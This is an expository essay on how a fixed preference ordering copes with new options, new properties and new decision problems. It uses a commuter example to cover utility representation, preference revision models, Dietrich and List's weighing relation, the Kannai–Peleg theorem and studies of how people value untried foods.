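# How new options and new decision problems strain a fixed preference ordering

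## What a preference ordering is and what maximisation asks of it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and values should guide its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The standard theory starts from a ranking of the agent's options and counts a choice as rational when no available option ranks higher. But people mostly form their rankings over things they already know. When they later meet a new product, a kind of experience they have never had, or an old choice in unfamiliar wording, it is an open question how far their existing ranking settles what they should pick.

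### The ranking

A commuter can get to work by bicycle, by bus or on foot. She prefers cycling to taking the bus, and taking the bus to walking. Preferring one option to another means judging it more desirable, even if she dislikes both. If she judges two options equally good, she is indifferent between them. Theorists usually define both preference and indifference using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. She prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. The relation's domain is the set of options it covers, which here are the three ways of getting to work.

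The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two standard conditions on such a relation:

- **Completeness:** for any two options A and B in the domain, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Since the commuter ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above walking, she ranks cycling above walking.

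A preference ordering is a ranking that is both complete and transitive. Philosophers dispute both conditions. Completeness looks reasonable when all the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. (An agent with gaps in her ranking can often still choose. If she knows which of five objects she likes best, she need not rank the other four.) The trouble with transitivity is clearest in cases of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes an old example with a thousand cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbours. Transitivity would then make her indifferent between the unsweetened cup and the one with 999 grains,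 but she is not. One can reply that this reflects limits of human taste that an ideally rational agent would not have.

A preference ordering is complete only relative to a domain, the set of options it ranks. The commuter's ranking of bicycle, bus and walking is complete for those three options, but it does not include a tram.

### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that one option gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent finds it at least as good. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent's ranking is complete and transitive.

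The reason is simple enough to give in full. Let each option's number be the count of options in the domain that it is at least as good as, itself included. Cycling gets 3, the bus 2, walking 1. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower. If A is not at least as good as B, completeness puts B strictly above A. B's count then takes in everything in A's count and B itself besides, so it is higher. In the other direction, numbers are themselves complete and transitive: of any two, one is at least as large as the other, and they never run in a circle. No assignment of numbers can therefore match a ranking that has gaps or cycles. (With infinitely many options the result can fail, and some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function.)

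Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, such as 100, 2 and −7. The distances between them mean nothing so far, and the numbers don't measure pleasure. Economists before the twentieth century mostly thought of utility as pleasure and derived preferences from it. Vilfredo Pareto reversed this, arguing that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and preference became the basic notion.

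So saying that the commuter maximises utility means only that she takes an available option that her ordering ranks at least as high as every other available one. If the bicycle has a puncture, she takes the bus. She doesn't need to calculate anything or have any numbers in mind.

### What "fixed" adds

So far, the commuter could have one valid ordering on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, or one ordering when she chooses and another when she names prices. Economists normally assume that one ranking holds across times, menus (the sets of options on offer), descriptions and ways of responding. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), writing in *Anomalies*, a column on findings that standard economics struggles to explain, described the discipline as marked by the belief that agents have "stable, well-defined preferences". In an earlier *Anomalies* column, Tversky and Thaler (1990) described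 the traditional assumption as a fixed preference order that any reliable method of asking will capture.

Stability across menus means that taking away options the agent would not have chosen does not change her choice. Erna, a polite dinner guest in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks this rule. Offered the last apple or nothing, she takes nothing. If the bowl also holds an orange, she takes the apple. No single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. A natural reply is that she is ranking more specific options, since taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking an apple and leaving an orange. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in this way, arguing that if the context matters to the agent, it belongs in the description of the option. This reply works for Erna, but each redescription adds to the domain an option that the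 old ranking did not contain, and a theorist who redescribes freely enough can make any behaviour look consistent.

Stability across descriptions means that an option keeps the same place in the ranking under any accurate description. It should not matter to the commuter whether the timetable describes the bus as late one day in ten or on time nine days in ten. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, held that people's preferences are not in general stable in this way and can change with the description of the decision problem.

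The corresponding condition on ways of responding is procedure invariance. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) defines it as the requirement that strategically equivalent methods of eliciting preferences yield the same preference order. If the commuter would choose a bicycle voucher over a bus pass, her lowest selling price should be higher for the voucher than for the pass. Psychologists have found many people who choose one of two gambles but put the higher price on the other, a pattern known as preference reversal.

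The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* that without both kinds of invariance, nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of utility. Strictly, one utility function might still fit her choices and another the prices she sets. But no single function would account for both, so there would be no clear answer to which of the two she ought to maximise.

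### New information and new wants

Stability over time needs more care, because a ranking can change in ways that no decision theorist would object to. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best known account of choice under uncertainty, distinguishes acts, states of the world that the agent cannot control, and the consequences of each act in each state. Here are the acts, states and consequences for the commuter's morning, with her utility for each consequence in brackets.

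| Act | Dry morning | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Brisk, dry ride (10) | Soaking ride (0) |
| Take the bus | Dull, dry trip (6) | Dull, dry trip (6) |

Here the distances between the numbers do matter. The 6 means she is indifferent between the bus trip and a gamble with a 60% chance of the dry ride and a 40% chance of the soaking. Changing the 10 to a 7 would keep the consequences in the same order but could change which act ranks highest.

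An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. If she puts the chance of rain at 20%, cycling has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 6 for the bus, so she cycles. Then she hears a forecast and raises the chance of rain to 70%. The expected utility of cycling drops to 3, so she takes the bus. Her ranking of the two acts has reversed without any change in her ranking of the three consequences. The standard theory easily accounts for this kind of information-driven change.

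Now suppose there was no forecast. Over the winter she has come to love reading on the bus, and the trip is now worth 9 to her. With the chance of rain back at 20%, cycling still scores 8, so she takes the bus. What she wants has changed, though her beliefs about the weather have not. Philosophers call this a fundamental preference change.

An observer sees the same thing in both cases, a cyclist who has switched to the bus, and could explain every such switch by new information. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and that apparent changes in taste have other causes. On their account, a follower of fashion wants social distinction all along, and only the clothes that confer it change. This approach sometimes gives the better explanation, but it is less convincing when the change in taste has a plausible bodily cause.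 What people eat varies with their blood sugar, for example, and it would be odd to insist that a hungry person has merely learnt something about food.

News can also change wants directly. The commuter may lose all pleasure in cycling after a friend dies in a cycling accident, even if the accident gives her no reason to think her own route more dangerous. Her new preference does not follow from her old wants together with the new fact. The available options can themselves provide information. A visitor who would happily stay for tea may go home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer is evidence about what sort of evening it will be.

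### Three kinds of novelty

A decision problem consists of a set of available options, a description of those options, and the kind of response the agent must give, such as choosing, pricing or rating. The commuter can encounter something new in three different ways.

**A new option made of familiar properties.** When a tram line opens, the commuter has never ranked the tram, but she knows what fares, journey times and crowded carriages are like, and has traded them off before. Whether her old ranking determines the tram's place in it depends on how much structure the ranking has. Economists often treat options as bundles, lists of how many units of each good they contain, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes two assumptions that let a few comparisons fix a great many others. Preferences are monotone if more of some good, with no less of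 any other, is always better. They are homothetic if someone who is indifferent between two bundles remains indifferent when both are multiplied by the same factor. Say the commuter is indifferent between ten bus rides and a bundle of four bus rides and two taxi rides. If her preferences are homothetic, she is indifferent between twenty bus rides and eight bus rides with four taxi rides. If they are also monotone, she prefers eight bus rides with five taxi rides to the twenty bus rides, even if she has never compared them. But completeness and transitivity do not imply either assumption, so her preferences may not satisfy them. Both also assume that she cares about the goods themselves, whereas someone's preference between a load of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house or build one.

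**A new outcome or property.** A river ferry starts running, and she has never been on a boat. She can compare the fare and journey time as before, but she has no attitude yet to the rocking, which none of her earlier comparisons involved.

**A new problem over familiar options.** Her employer offers to subsidise travel and asks how much money a month of cycling and a month of bus rides are each worth to her. She has ranked the two many times but has never had to price either.

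The tram and the ferry's rocking are new preference elements, that is, options, outcomes or properties that the existing ordering has never ranked or taken into account. The employer's question introduces no new elements. If her prices disagree with her choices, the reason cannot be that the domain was too small, so the disagreement casts doubt on whether she ever had one fixed ranking of the familiar options. Real cases often combine several kinds of novelty. The ferry is a new option and also has a new property, and a survey that asks her to price it would add a new decision problem.

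### What a stated preference reports

The definitions leave open what sort of thing a preference is. Many economists use the word for a pattern in actual or possible choices. Preferences in this sense are automatically complete, since a person who has to choose always chooses something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. Preferences in this sense can be incomplete, because a person may not have made the judgment yet.

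Suppose the commuter says in a survey that a ferry ticket is worth four pounds to her. Tversky and Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to distinguish three views of such an answer, in a passage Slovic quotes at the start of his article. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, her value for the ticket already exists, as her body temperature does, and she reports it as best she can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls them as they are. On this view, she knows her values directly, as she knows the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, she had no value for the ticket before the survey question and constructed the four pounds while answering it.

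These views are hard to tell apart by experiment. If people knew their values the way they know multiplication tables, they should give matching answers to equivalent questions, so a systematic mismatch counts against that view. But the mismatch is compatible both with construction and with a real value that one of the questions measures badly. Tversky and Thaler judged that the research they reviewed fitted construction best. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts that the economist Charles Plott instead proposed that people have stable preferences which they discover through practice, and that Kahneman rejected this hypothesis. Different views may also fit different preferences of the same person. The commuter may know that she prefers the bicycle to the bus, but have had no opinion about the ferry until somebody asked.

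## What an existing ranking implies about a new option

The commuter ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above walking. When the tram line opens, she could rank the tram above cycling, between cycling and the bus, between the bus and walking, or below walking. She could also rank it equal to any one of the three, which makes seven possible places. In general, a strict ranking of n options (one without ties) has n + 1 gaps and n possible ties, so there are 2n + 1 places for a new option. The enlarged ranking is complete and transitive in every case, so these two conditions give her no reason to pick one place over another. Having ranked more options beforehand doesn't help either, since a ranking of a hundred options leaves 201 places.

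The old ranking does make the search short. She can first compare the tram with the bus, her middle option. If they tie, she has finished. If the tram is better, transitivity puts it above walking too, and she only has to compare it with cycling. Someone with a thousand ranked options needs at most ten comparisons if each one halves the remaining options. If she only wants to decide how to travel today, she just needs to compare the tram with the best other available option. But each comparison requires a new judgement about the tram that doesn't follow from her existing ranking.

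### Adding an option and repairing the ranking

In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguished four kinds of preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes them roughly as follows:

- **Revision:** the agent acquires a preference, for instance for the bus over cycling.
- **Contraction:** she gives up a preference.
- **Addition:** she adds an option to those under consideration.
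- **Subtraction:** she removes an option from those under consideration.

If the commuter stops considering the bus, her ranking of cycling and walking doesn't change and is still complete and transitive. But if she adds the tram to her options, it is unranked until she makes enough comparisons to single out one of the seven places. Those comparisons have to be consistent with each other and with the old ranking.

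One comparison with the tram cannot conflict with her old ranking, because that ranking doesn't include the tram, but two comparisons can. Suppose she enjoys her first ride and judges the tram better than cycling, then has a crowded ride and judges walking better than the tram. By transitivity, walking is better than cycling, which contradicts her old ranking. Her preferences then run in a circle: she prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to walking, walking to the tram, and the tram to cycling.

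Several theorists have modelled the repair as a minimal change, in which the agent keeps the new comparisons and gives up as little of the old ranking as she can. Haret and Wallner's procedure in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) starts with the new comparisons and any old ones that play no part in the conflict. It then restores the remaining old comparisons between neighbours, the most firmly held first, skipping any that would make the ranking circular. If the commuter holds "cycling over the bus" more firmly than "the bus over walking", her new ranking is walking, tram, cycling, bus. If she holds "the bus over walking" more firmly, it is bus, walking, tram, cycling. If she holds both equally firmly, she loses both, and the bus has no place in the ranking.

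So the repair depends on how firm each of her comparisons is, and her ranking of the options does not contain that information. Choosing whichever new ranking is closest to the old one may not get around this, as Haret and Wallner (2022) show in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. A streaming service believes that a user prefers arthouse films to biopics and biopics to comedies. The user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. Three strict rankings fit this report. Comedy > biopic > arthouse reverses all three of the old pairs, while comedy > arthouse > biopic and biopic > comedy > arthouse each reverse two, so counting reversals does not decide between the last two.

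The same tie appears when we count discarded preferences. In an example from Alechina, Liu and Logan's *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alice ranks apples above pears, pears above oranges and oranges above bananas. She then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them to apples. She has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas and at least two others. She can drop her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, which moves bananas to the top, or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges, which moves apples to the bottom. Both repairs discard the same number of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in a similar case about brands of mustard, that one remedy is to specify in advance which item should move, but this again requires extra information.

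A new option that comes with many comparisons could easily create a practical difficulty too, because the agent may have to drop several preferences at once. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that drops a single preference in time proportional to the number of options. But when several must be dropped together, finding the smallest sufficient set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

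All these models also assume that when new comparisons conflict with the existing ranking, the ranking should change. Haret and Wallner stipulate this, and they aim to make repairs coherent while leaving open which repair is right. The commuter might reasonably keep her old ranking and withdraw one of her two judgements about the tram, since she formed each after a single ride.

A discovery can seem to overturn an old preference without making the ranking circular. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a diner who would rather eat fish than soup. She then eats a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, with or without turmeric. The paper treats this as a revision of the old ranking and not merely an extension of it. That is right if she used to prefer fish to soup of any kind,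 because she has found an exception and must give up the general preference. But if she preferred fish only to the soups she knew, she can keep that preference and add turmeric soup at the top. The paper's model treats general preferences as defaults, which hold until the agent meets a case that defeats them.

### Ranking options by their properties

So far the ranking has treated options as mere labels, so it cannot use what the commuter may know about the tram, for instance that it is much like a bus but smoother. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff argues that Richard Bradley's model of preference change, a rival to Hansson's approach that uses probabilities and utilities, disregards similarity, among other things. The usual remedy is to rank options by their properties, so that a new option's place follows from properties the agent has already weighed.

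The simplest version is a list of priorities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a house buyer cares first about cost, then about quality, then about the neighbourhood. A house that fits her budget beats one that doesn't, whatever else is true of them. Quality matters only between houses that are equal on cost, and the neighbourhood only between houses equal on both. Three yes-or-no properties give eight kinds of house, and her priorities rank all eight. Any new house belongs to one of these kinds, so she knows its place as soon as she knows its properties. The drawback is that she can never trade one property against another, so a ruin just inside her budget beats a perfect house just outside it.

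Weights allow such trade-offs. Let the commuter score each way of travelling for speed and for comfort:

- A, cycling: (8, 2)
- B, the bus: (5, 4)
- C, walking: (1, 5)

She gives speed a weight w between 0 and 1 and comfort the remaining 1 − w. Cycling is then worth 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, the bus 4 + w, and walking 5 − 4w. Cycling beats the bus when w is above 0.4, and the bus beats walking when w is above 0.2. So every weight above 0.4 yields her ranking of cycling first, the bus second and walking third, and someone who knows only the ranking can't tell which of these weights is hers.

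The tram, N, scores (4, 7), slower than the bus but very comfortable. It is worth 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w. That is more than cycling if w is below 5/9, and more than the bus if w is below 3/4. It is always more than walking, which is both slower and less comfortable. Here are three weights that all fit her old ranking:

| Weight on speed | Cycling (A) | Bus (B) | Walking (C) | Tram (N) | The tram comes |
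|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | first |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | second |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.6 | third |

Between 0.4 and 5/9 the tram is best, between 5/9 and 3/4 it is second, and above 3/4 it is third. (At exactly 5/9 it ties with cycling, and at 3/4 with the bus.) The properties exclude two of the original seven places: last place and a tie with walking. But the old ranking is still compatible with three different strict places for the tram, and if the tram is best, she will take it tomorrow morning instead of cycling.

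More old comparisons would narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose she had also chosen cycling over a lift from a colleague, which scores (6, 5). The lift is worth 5 + w, so w, her weight on speed, must be above 0.6, and the tram cannot be best. A single exact indifference would fix w completely. If she instead finds cycling exactly as good as some route scoring (5, 6.5), she is willing to give up three points of speed for four and a half of comfort, and w must be 0.6. So ranking more options beforehand helps with weights, unlike with labels.

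Adding weighted scores also makes sense only if a step from 2 to 4 in comfort is worth as much to her as a step from 4 to 6. If it isn't, she needs a value function that converts each level of comfort into its worth to her, and her old ranking may fit many such functions as well.

### Dietrich and List's weighing relation

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a more general model that doesn't need numbers. An option either has or lacks each property, and only some properties influence the agent's preferences at any given time. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient and their set, M, the agent's motivational state. The agent has one preference ordering for each state she could be in. A single weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, determines all of these orderings. In state M, she finds x at least as good as y exactly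 when the weighing relation ranks x's salient properties at least as high as y's.

Their example has four cakes, which differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When both properties are salient, the agent ranks the cakes in that order. When only sweetness is salient, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes and prefers either to the other two. When neither property is salient, she doesn't care which cake she gets.

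Two axioms connect her states with her preferences:

- If two options have the same salient properties, she is indifferent between them.
- If further properties become salient and neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent's orderings satisfy both axioms if and only if one weighing relation generates them all. The result requires that whenever two motivational states are possible for the agent, the state made up of the properties they share is possible too.

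The proof depends on the shared state. Suppose x′ has the same salient properties in state M′ as x has in state M, and y′ has the same ones in M′ as y has in M. Moving from M to the shared state drops only properties that x and y both lack, so by the second axiom her preference between them stays the same. The same is true of x′ and y′ when moving from M′. In the shared state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, as do y and y′, so by the first axiom she is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′. Her preference between x and y therefore matches her preference between x′ and y′, and she can be said to rank the property combinations themselves.

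If a new option has the same salient properties as a familiar one, the model ranks the two equally. If its combination of properties is new, the model is much less help. Dietrich and List show that the agent's preferences determine the weighing relation only for combinations that occur together among her options. Suppose her bakery has never sold a cake that is both sweet and healthy. Her preferences over the other three kinds of cake rank "healthy" above "sweet" and "sweet" above neither, but they don't determine where "sweet and healthy" belongs. She might rank it first, or she might find that healthy sweet things taste of sweetener and rank it last.

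The stronger assumption that the weighing relation is separable closes this gap. Separability means that adding the same properties to two combinations never changes their order. "Sweet" ranks above having neither property, so "sweet and healthy" ranks above "healthy", and the new cake ranks first. Dietrich and List prove a second theorem for this case. It strengthens the second axiom to cover newly salient properties that both options have as well as those that both lack, and it requires every subset of a possible motivational state to be possible too. But they generally defend only the weaker axiom, because they don't want to rule out properties that affect each other.

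Weighted scores are separable. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2011) gives each option a position on several dimensions and derives an additive formula from similar axioms. An option's utility is the sum of the values of its positions on the salient dimensions, and each dimension keeps the same value function whichever others are salient. The result requires continuous preferences and at least three dimensions that can each produce a preference by themselves. The commuter's two-attribute formula satisfies the axioms, but two dimensions are too few for the axioms to guarantee such a formula.

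### Where properties stop helping

**A property may have no weight yet.** Suppose the commuter's weight on speed is known to be 0.6, and the new river ferry scores 6 for speed and 6 for comfort, leaving aside the rocking. The ferry is then worth 6 + r, where r is the value she places on the rocking. It comes first if r is above −0.4, second if r is between −1.4 and −0.4, third if r is between −3.4 and −1.4, and last if r is below −3.4. All seven places are open again, even though her old weights are fully known. More data about her commuting could not have helped, because bicycles, buses and pavements do not rock. The same problem arises with a list of priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three simple ways to insert a new property: at the top of the list, at the bottom, or beside the others with no order between them. The old list does not determine which to use.

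An agent in this position can sometimes assess part of the new option's value. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, consider a computer buyer who has read that quantum computers factor whole numbers faster than ordinary ones, but has never heard of the quantum states they depend on. She can still reason about what the speed would be worth to her. But if there are two kinds of quantum computer and she wants only one, she cannot specify it in a contract, because she lacks the concept that distinguishes them. Similarly, the commuter can value the effects of the ferry that she already understands, such as arriving early, and leave the rocking as an unknown. The argument so far concerns only what people's old preferences imply, and how they actually value things they have never tried is an empirical question.

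**Properties may interact.** The diner who discovered turmeric likes it in soup but not with fish, so no single weight for turmeric applies to every dish. She can make her preferences conditional, preferring turmeric given soup and no turmeric given fish. Computer scientists draw such conditions in a diagram called a CP-net (conditional preference network), which records only the dependencies that matter. Each interaction needs its own information. With ten yes-or-no properties, a separable additive ranking needs ten weights. If any property could interact with any other, the agent would have to rank up to 1,024 combinations, and a new option with an untried combination would be nearly as hard to place as one known only by its name.

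**The salient properties may change.** Dietrich and List mention someone who used to like rich food but, after suffering from gallstones, cares only whether food is healthy. If the commuter cares only about speed, her scores put the tram third, after cycling and the bus. If she cares only about comfort, the tram comes first and the order of the three old options reverses. A very comfortable new option might itself cause this shift by drawing her attention to comfort.

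Dietrich and List doubt that all such changes can be redescribed as learning, as a defender of fixed preferences might try to do. The agent would have needed to give some probability in advance to every outcome that later mattered, so she could never have been unaware of one. Learning also tends to rule possibilities out for good, whereas people can switch back and forth between preferences as the context changes. Some people also plan around changes in their own preferences. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. If his preferences were stable and only his information could change, he would not have this reason to stay away.

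They prefer to save the fixed ordering in another way, by defining it over options as the agent perceives them. Someone who cannot tell a café latte from a flat white perceives one drink and is indifferent between the two cups. Once she notices the difference, she perceives two drinks and may prefer one. On this reading, her weighing relation is itself a stable preference ordering over perceived options. But an observer who lists options as they appear on a menu no longer knows which options the ordering covers.

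### Schwarz's objection

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Schwarz accepts valuing options by their properties and sees Dietrich and List's model as a more flexible version of a standard method, but he disputes the claim that salient properties are the agent's reasons. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which cup colour is the only salient property predicts your choice correctly, but colour is not part of your reason. Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property salient. They could define a salient property as a reason for the agent's preference, but then they could not explain reasons in terms of salience.

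Schwarz adds that people use the word "reason" both for what they value and for facts that make an option a means to it. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella because the umbrella will keep you dry, but you probably value staying dry, not the rain. Dietrich and List's model covers what the agent values and leaves out facts like the rain.

The best reply to the point about cups is that a series of choices can distinguish between properties when a single choice cannot. This reply draws on Dietrich and List's discussion of how to test their model. They treat salience as a matter for psychology and link it to observable contexts. A complete hypothesis specifies which motivational states are possible, which contexts produce them, and how the agent weighs combinations of properties, and so it predicts the agent's preferences in every context. The colour hypothesis fits your one choice of coffee,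 but it also predicts that you will switch to tea when the café swaps the cups, so it fails if you still choose coffee.

This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that swapping the cups doesn't change what is salient. Dietrich and List accept that an observer whose prediction fails can always blame an auxiliary assumption of this kind. The perception reading also defines salience by how the agent sees the options rather than in terms of reasons. Dietrich and List can concede the umbrella case, because their model deliberately sets uncertainty aside and the rain is a matter of the agent's beliefs about which act will keep her dry.

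But Schwarz's example is more troublesome for new options than the reply suggests. Coffee in a blue cup is a new option, and the taste hypothesis and the colour hypothesis disagree about it even though they agree about every familiar drink. The commuter's old ranking left her weights open, but here the old choices don't even settle which properties have any weight.

### Sets of familiar options

An agent can also face a new option built entirely from things she has already ranked. Suppose a travel company sells a surprise pass, which lists several routes and gives the holder one of them. She can't choose which one and knows nothing about the odds. She has ranked every route on the pass, but not the pass itself.

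*Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) lists eighteen of the many possible rules for turning a ranking of items into a ranking of sets. One cautious rule counts a set as at least as good as another only if each of its members is at least as good as each member of the other. Another compares the worst members and uses the best members to break ties.

In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that no rule can have everything one might want. Take a finite set of items with a strict ranking, and look for a ranking of all its non-empty subsets that satisfies two axioms:

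- **Dominance:** adding an item that is better than every member of a set makes the set strictly better, and adding an item that is worse than every member makes it strictly worse.
- **Independence:** if set S is strictly better than set T, and neither contains item x, then S with x added is at least as good as T with x added.

The Kannai–Peleg theorem states that if there are six or more items, no complete and transitive ranking of the subsets satisfies both axioms.

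The proof uses six of the items, numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). The first step shows that, under the axioms, any set is exactly as good as the pair of its worst and best members. For example, {2, 3} is better than {2} by dominance, so by independence, adding 5 to both makes {2, 3, 5} at least as good as {2, 5}. Also by dominance, {5} is better than {3, 5}, so adding 2 to both makes {2, 5} at least as good as {2, 3, 5}. The two sets are therefore equally good, and the same argument works for any other set of three or more items.

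If {2, 5} were strictly better than {3}, then adding 6 to both would make {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. But {2, 5, 6} ties with {2, 3, 6}, since both have 2 as their worst member and 6 as their best, and {2, 3, 6} is strictly worse than {3, 6} by dominance. So {3} must be at least as good as {2, 5}. Dominance also makes {4} strictly better than {3}, and therefore strictly better than {2, 5}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. But {1, 2, 5} ties with {1, 4, 5}, which is strictly better than {1, 4} by dominance. This is a contradiction, so no such ranking exists.

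With five items or fewer, the two axioms are compatible, so the commuter with three or four routes can satisfy both. With six or more, she can still rank every set if she gives up one of the axioms. Suppose she thinks each route on a pass is equally likely and assigns six routes utilities from 1 to 6. Ranking passes by their average utility gives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies dominance but violates independence. The pass {2, 5} averages 3.5 and ranks above {3}, but after 6 is added to both, {2, 5, 6} averages about 4.3 and ranks below {3, 6}, which averages 4.5. She has a good reason for the reversal, because the best route has a one in two chance on the shorter pass and only one in three on the longer. Independence seems like the wrong requirement in this setting. If she instead ranks passes by their worst route, she keeps independence but loses dominance, since adding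 a better route no longer counts as an improvement.

She can also keep both axioms and give up completeness. She could rank one set at least as high as another only when its worst member is at least as good as the other's worst and its best member is at least as good as the other's best. Logicians call this the Egli–Milner comparison. It is transitive and satisfies both axioms, but it leaves {2, 5} and {3} unranked.

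The theorem is also relevant only where its axioms are reasonable. If the holder of the pass could pick her own route each day, adding a bad route would not harm her, and she could rank passes by their best route. The theorem does not prevent a single new option, such as the tram, from being added to an existing ranking, since all 2n + 1 places for it are consistent.

So an agent with a complete ranking of the items must still choose a rule for comparing sets of them, and Chang suggests that this rule may change. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description mentions survivors, and the gamble when it mentions deaths. On Chang's interpretation, they rank the outcomes the same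 way throughout, but mentioning survivors leads them to compare the worst outcomes, where 200 saved beats none, and mentioning deaths leads them to compare the best, where 600 saved beats 200. This account ignores the stated odds, which people presumably notice, but it shows how a change of wording could reverse someone's choice between two programmes without changing how they rank the outcomes.

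## How people value options they have never tried

Suppose someone asks the commuter what a ticket for the new ferry is worth to her. Her old ranking doesn't contain the answer, but she will probably still give one. She knows how a swaying train feels and what the air is like by the river, and she can combine these memories to guess what the crossing would be like. Then she has to convert the guess into pounds. Neuroscientists have studied how people combine such memories, and behavioural economists have studied how they arrive at the number, which can depend on things unrelated to the ferry.

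### Building a value from memories

Neuroscientists made thirteen new foods, such as tea-jelly and an avocado-raspberry smoothie, each by combining two familiar foods that their volunteers had not tasted together. Nineteen people looked at the new foods without tasting or smelling them, then chose between pairs of them in a brain scanner. The researchers wanted to know whether people think about tea-jelly by recalling tea and jelly.

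Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many cells, so it can't show directly which cells respond to what. The researchers therefore used a method called repetition suppression, which relies on cells responding less to something when it is repeated. If the response to tea-jelly is weaker straight after tea than straight after avocado, then tea-jelly probably engages some of the same cells as tea. The volunteers had tasted the ingredients shortly beforehand and learnt to associate each food with two abstract shapes. In the scanner they saw one shape after another and imagined the taste of each food, so similar-looking pictures cannot explain the results.

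In the first third of the session, a new food did produce a weaker response after one of its own ingredients than after an ingredient of another food. This happened in the hippocampus, which helps people remember particular episodes, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active in many tasks involving value. In the medial prefrontal cortex, tea and jelly also came to weaken the response to each other, as if imagining them together had linked them. Across the whole session, this link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more highly, even after accounting for the value of the ingredients. The correlations were 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus.

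The suppression between a new food and its ingredients shrank in the other two thirds of the session, although nobody had tasted anything new and the volunteers were becoming faster and more accurate at imagining the foods. The most natural explanation is that after picturing tea-jelly several times, people have a memory of tea-jelly itself and no longer need to assemble it. Tasting a new food once seems to have a similar effect. A second group of twenty people, who had sampled each new food once before the experiment, showed less suppression, clearly in the hippocampus and marginally in the medial prefrontal cortex.

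The groups were small, with about twenty people in each, and shared brain activity doesn't show whether the imagined values were accurate. People who had tasted the foods and people who had only imagined them did give them similar values on average. The researchers could have missed a fair-sized difference with groups this small, but there is no sign that the imagined values were badly off. The speed of the change also makes it harder to distinguish constructing a preference from retrieving one. A commuter who has pictured the ferry crossing a few times may report her value for it as if she had always had it.

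People do not simply add up the values of the parts, even when they know the parts well. Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, asked fourteen people how much they would pay for snacks, for small household goods and for pairs of these. A single food averaged $3.34 and a pair of foods $5.96. The best straight-line formula for the value of a pair was 83 cents plus 0.73 times the value of each item. By this formula, two items worth $4 each make a pair worth $6.67. Someone who added the values would rank that pair above a single item worth $7, but the participants' own prices would rank it below. (For very cheap items the formula gives slightly more than the sum, because of the 83 cents.)

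The discount was largest for two copies of the same item, at a weight of 0.61 each. Economists would expect this, since a second umbrella is usually worth less than the first. But pairs of a food and an object also had weights of only about 0.71, even though a snack is a poor substitute for an umbrella. So the additive formulas that can extend an old ranking to a new option are likely to overvalue many combinations.

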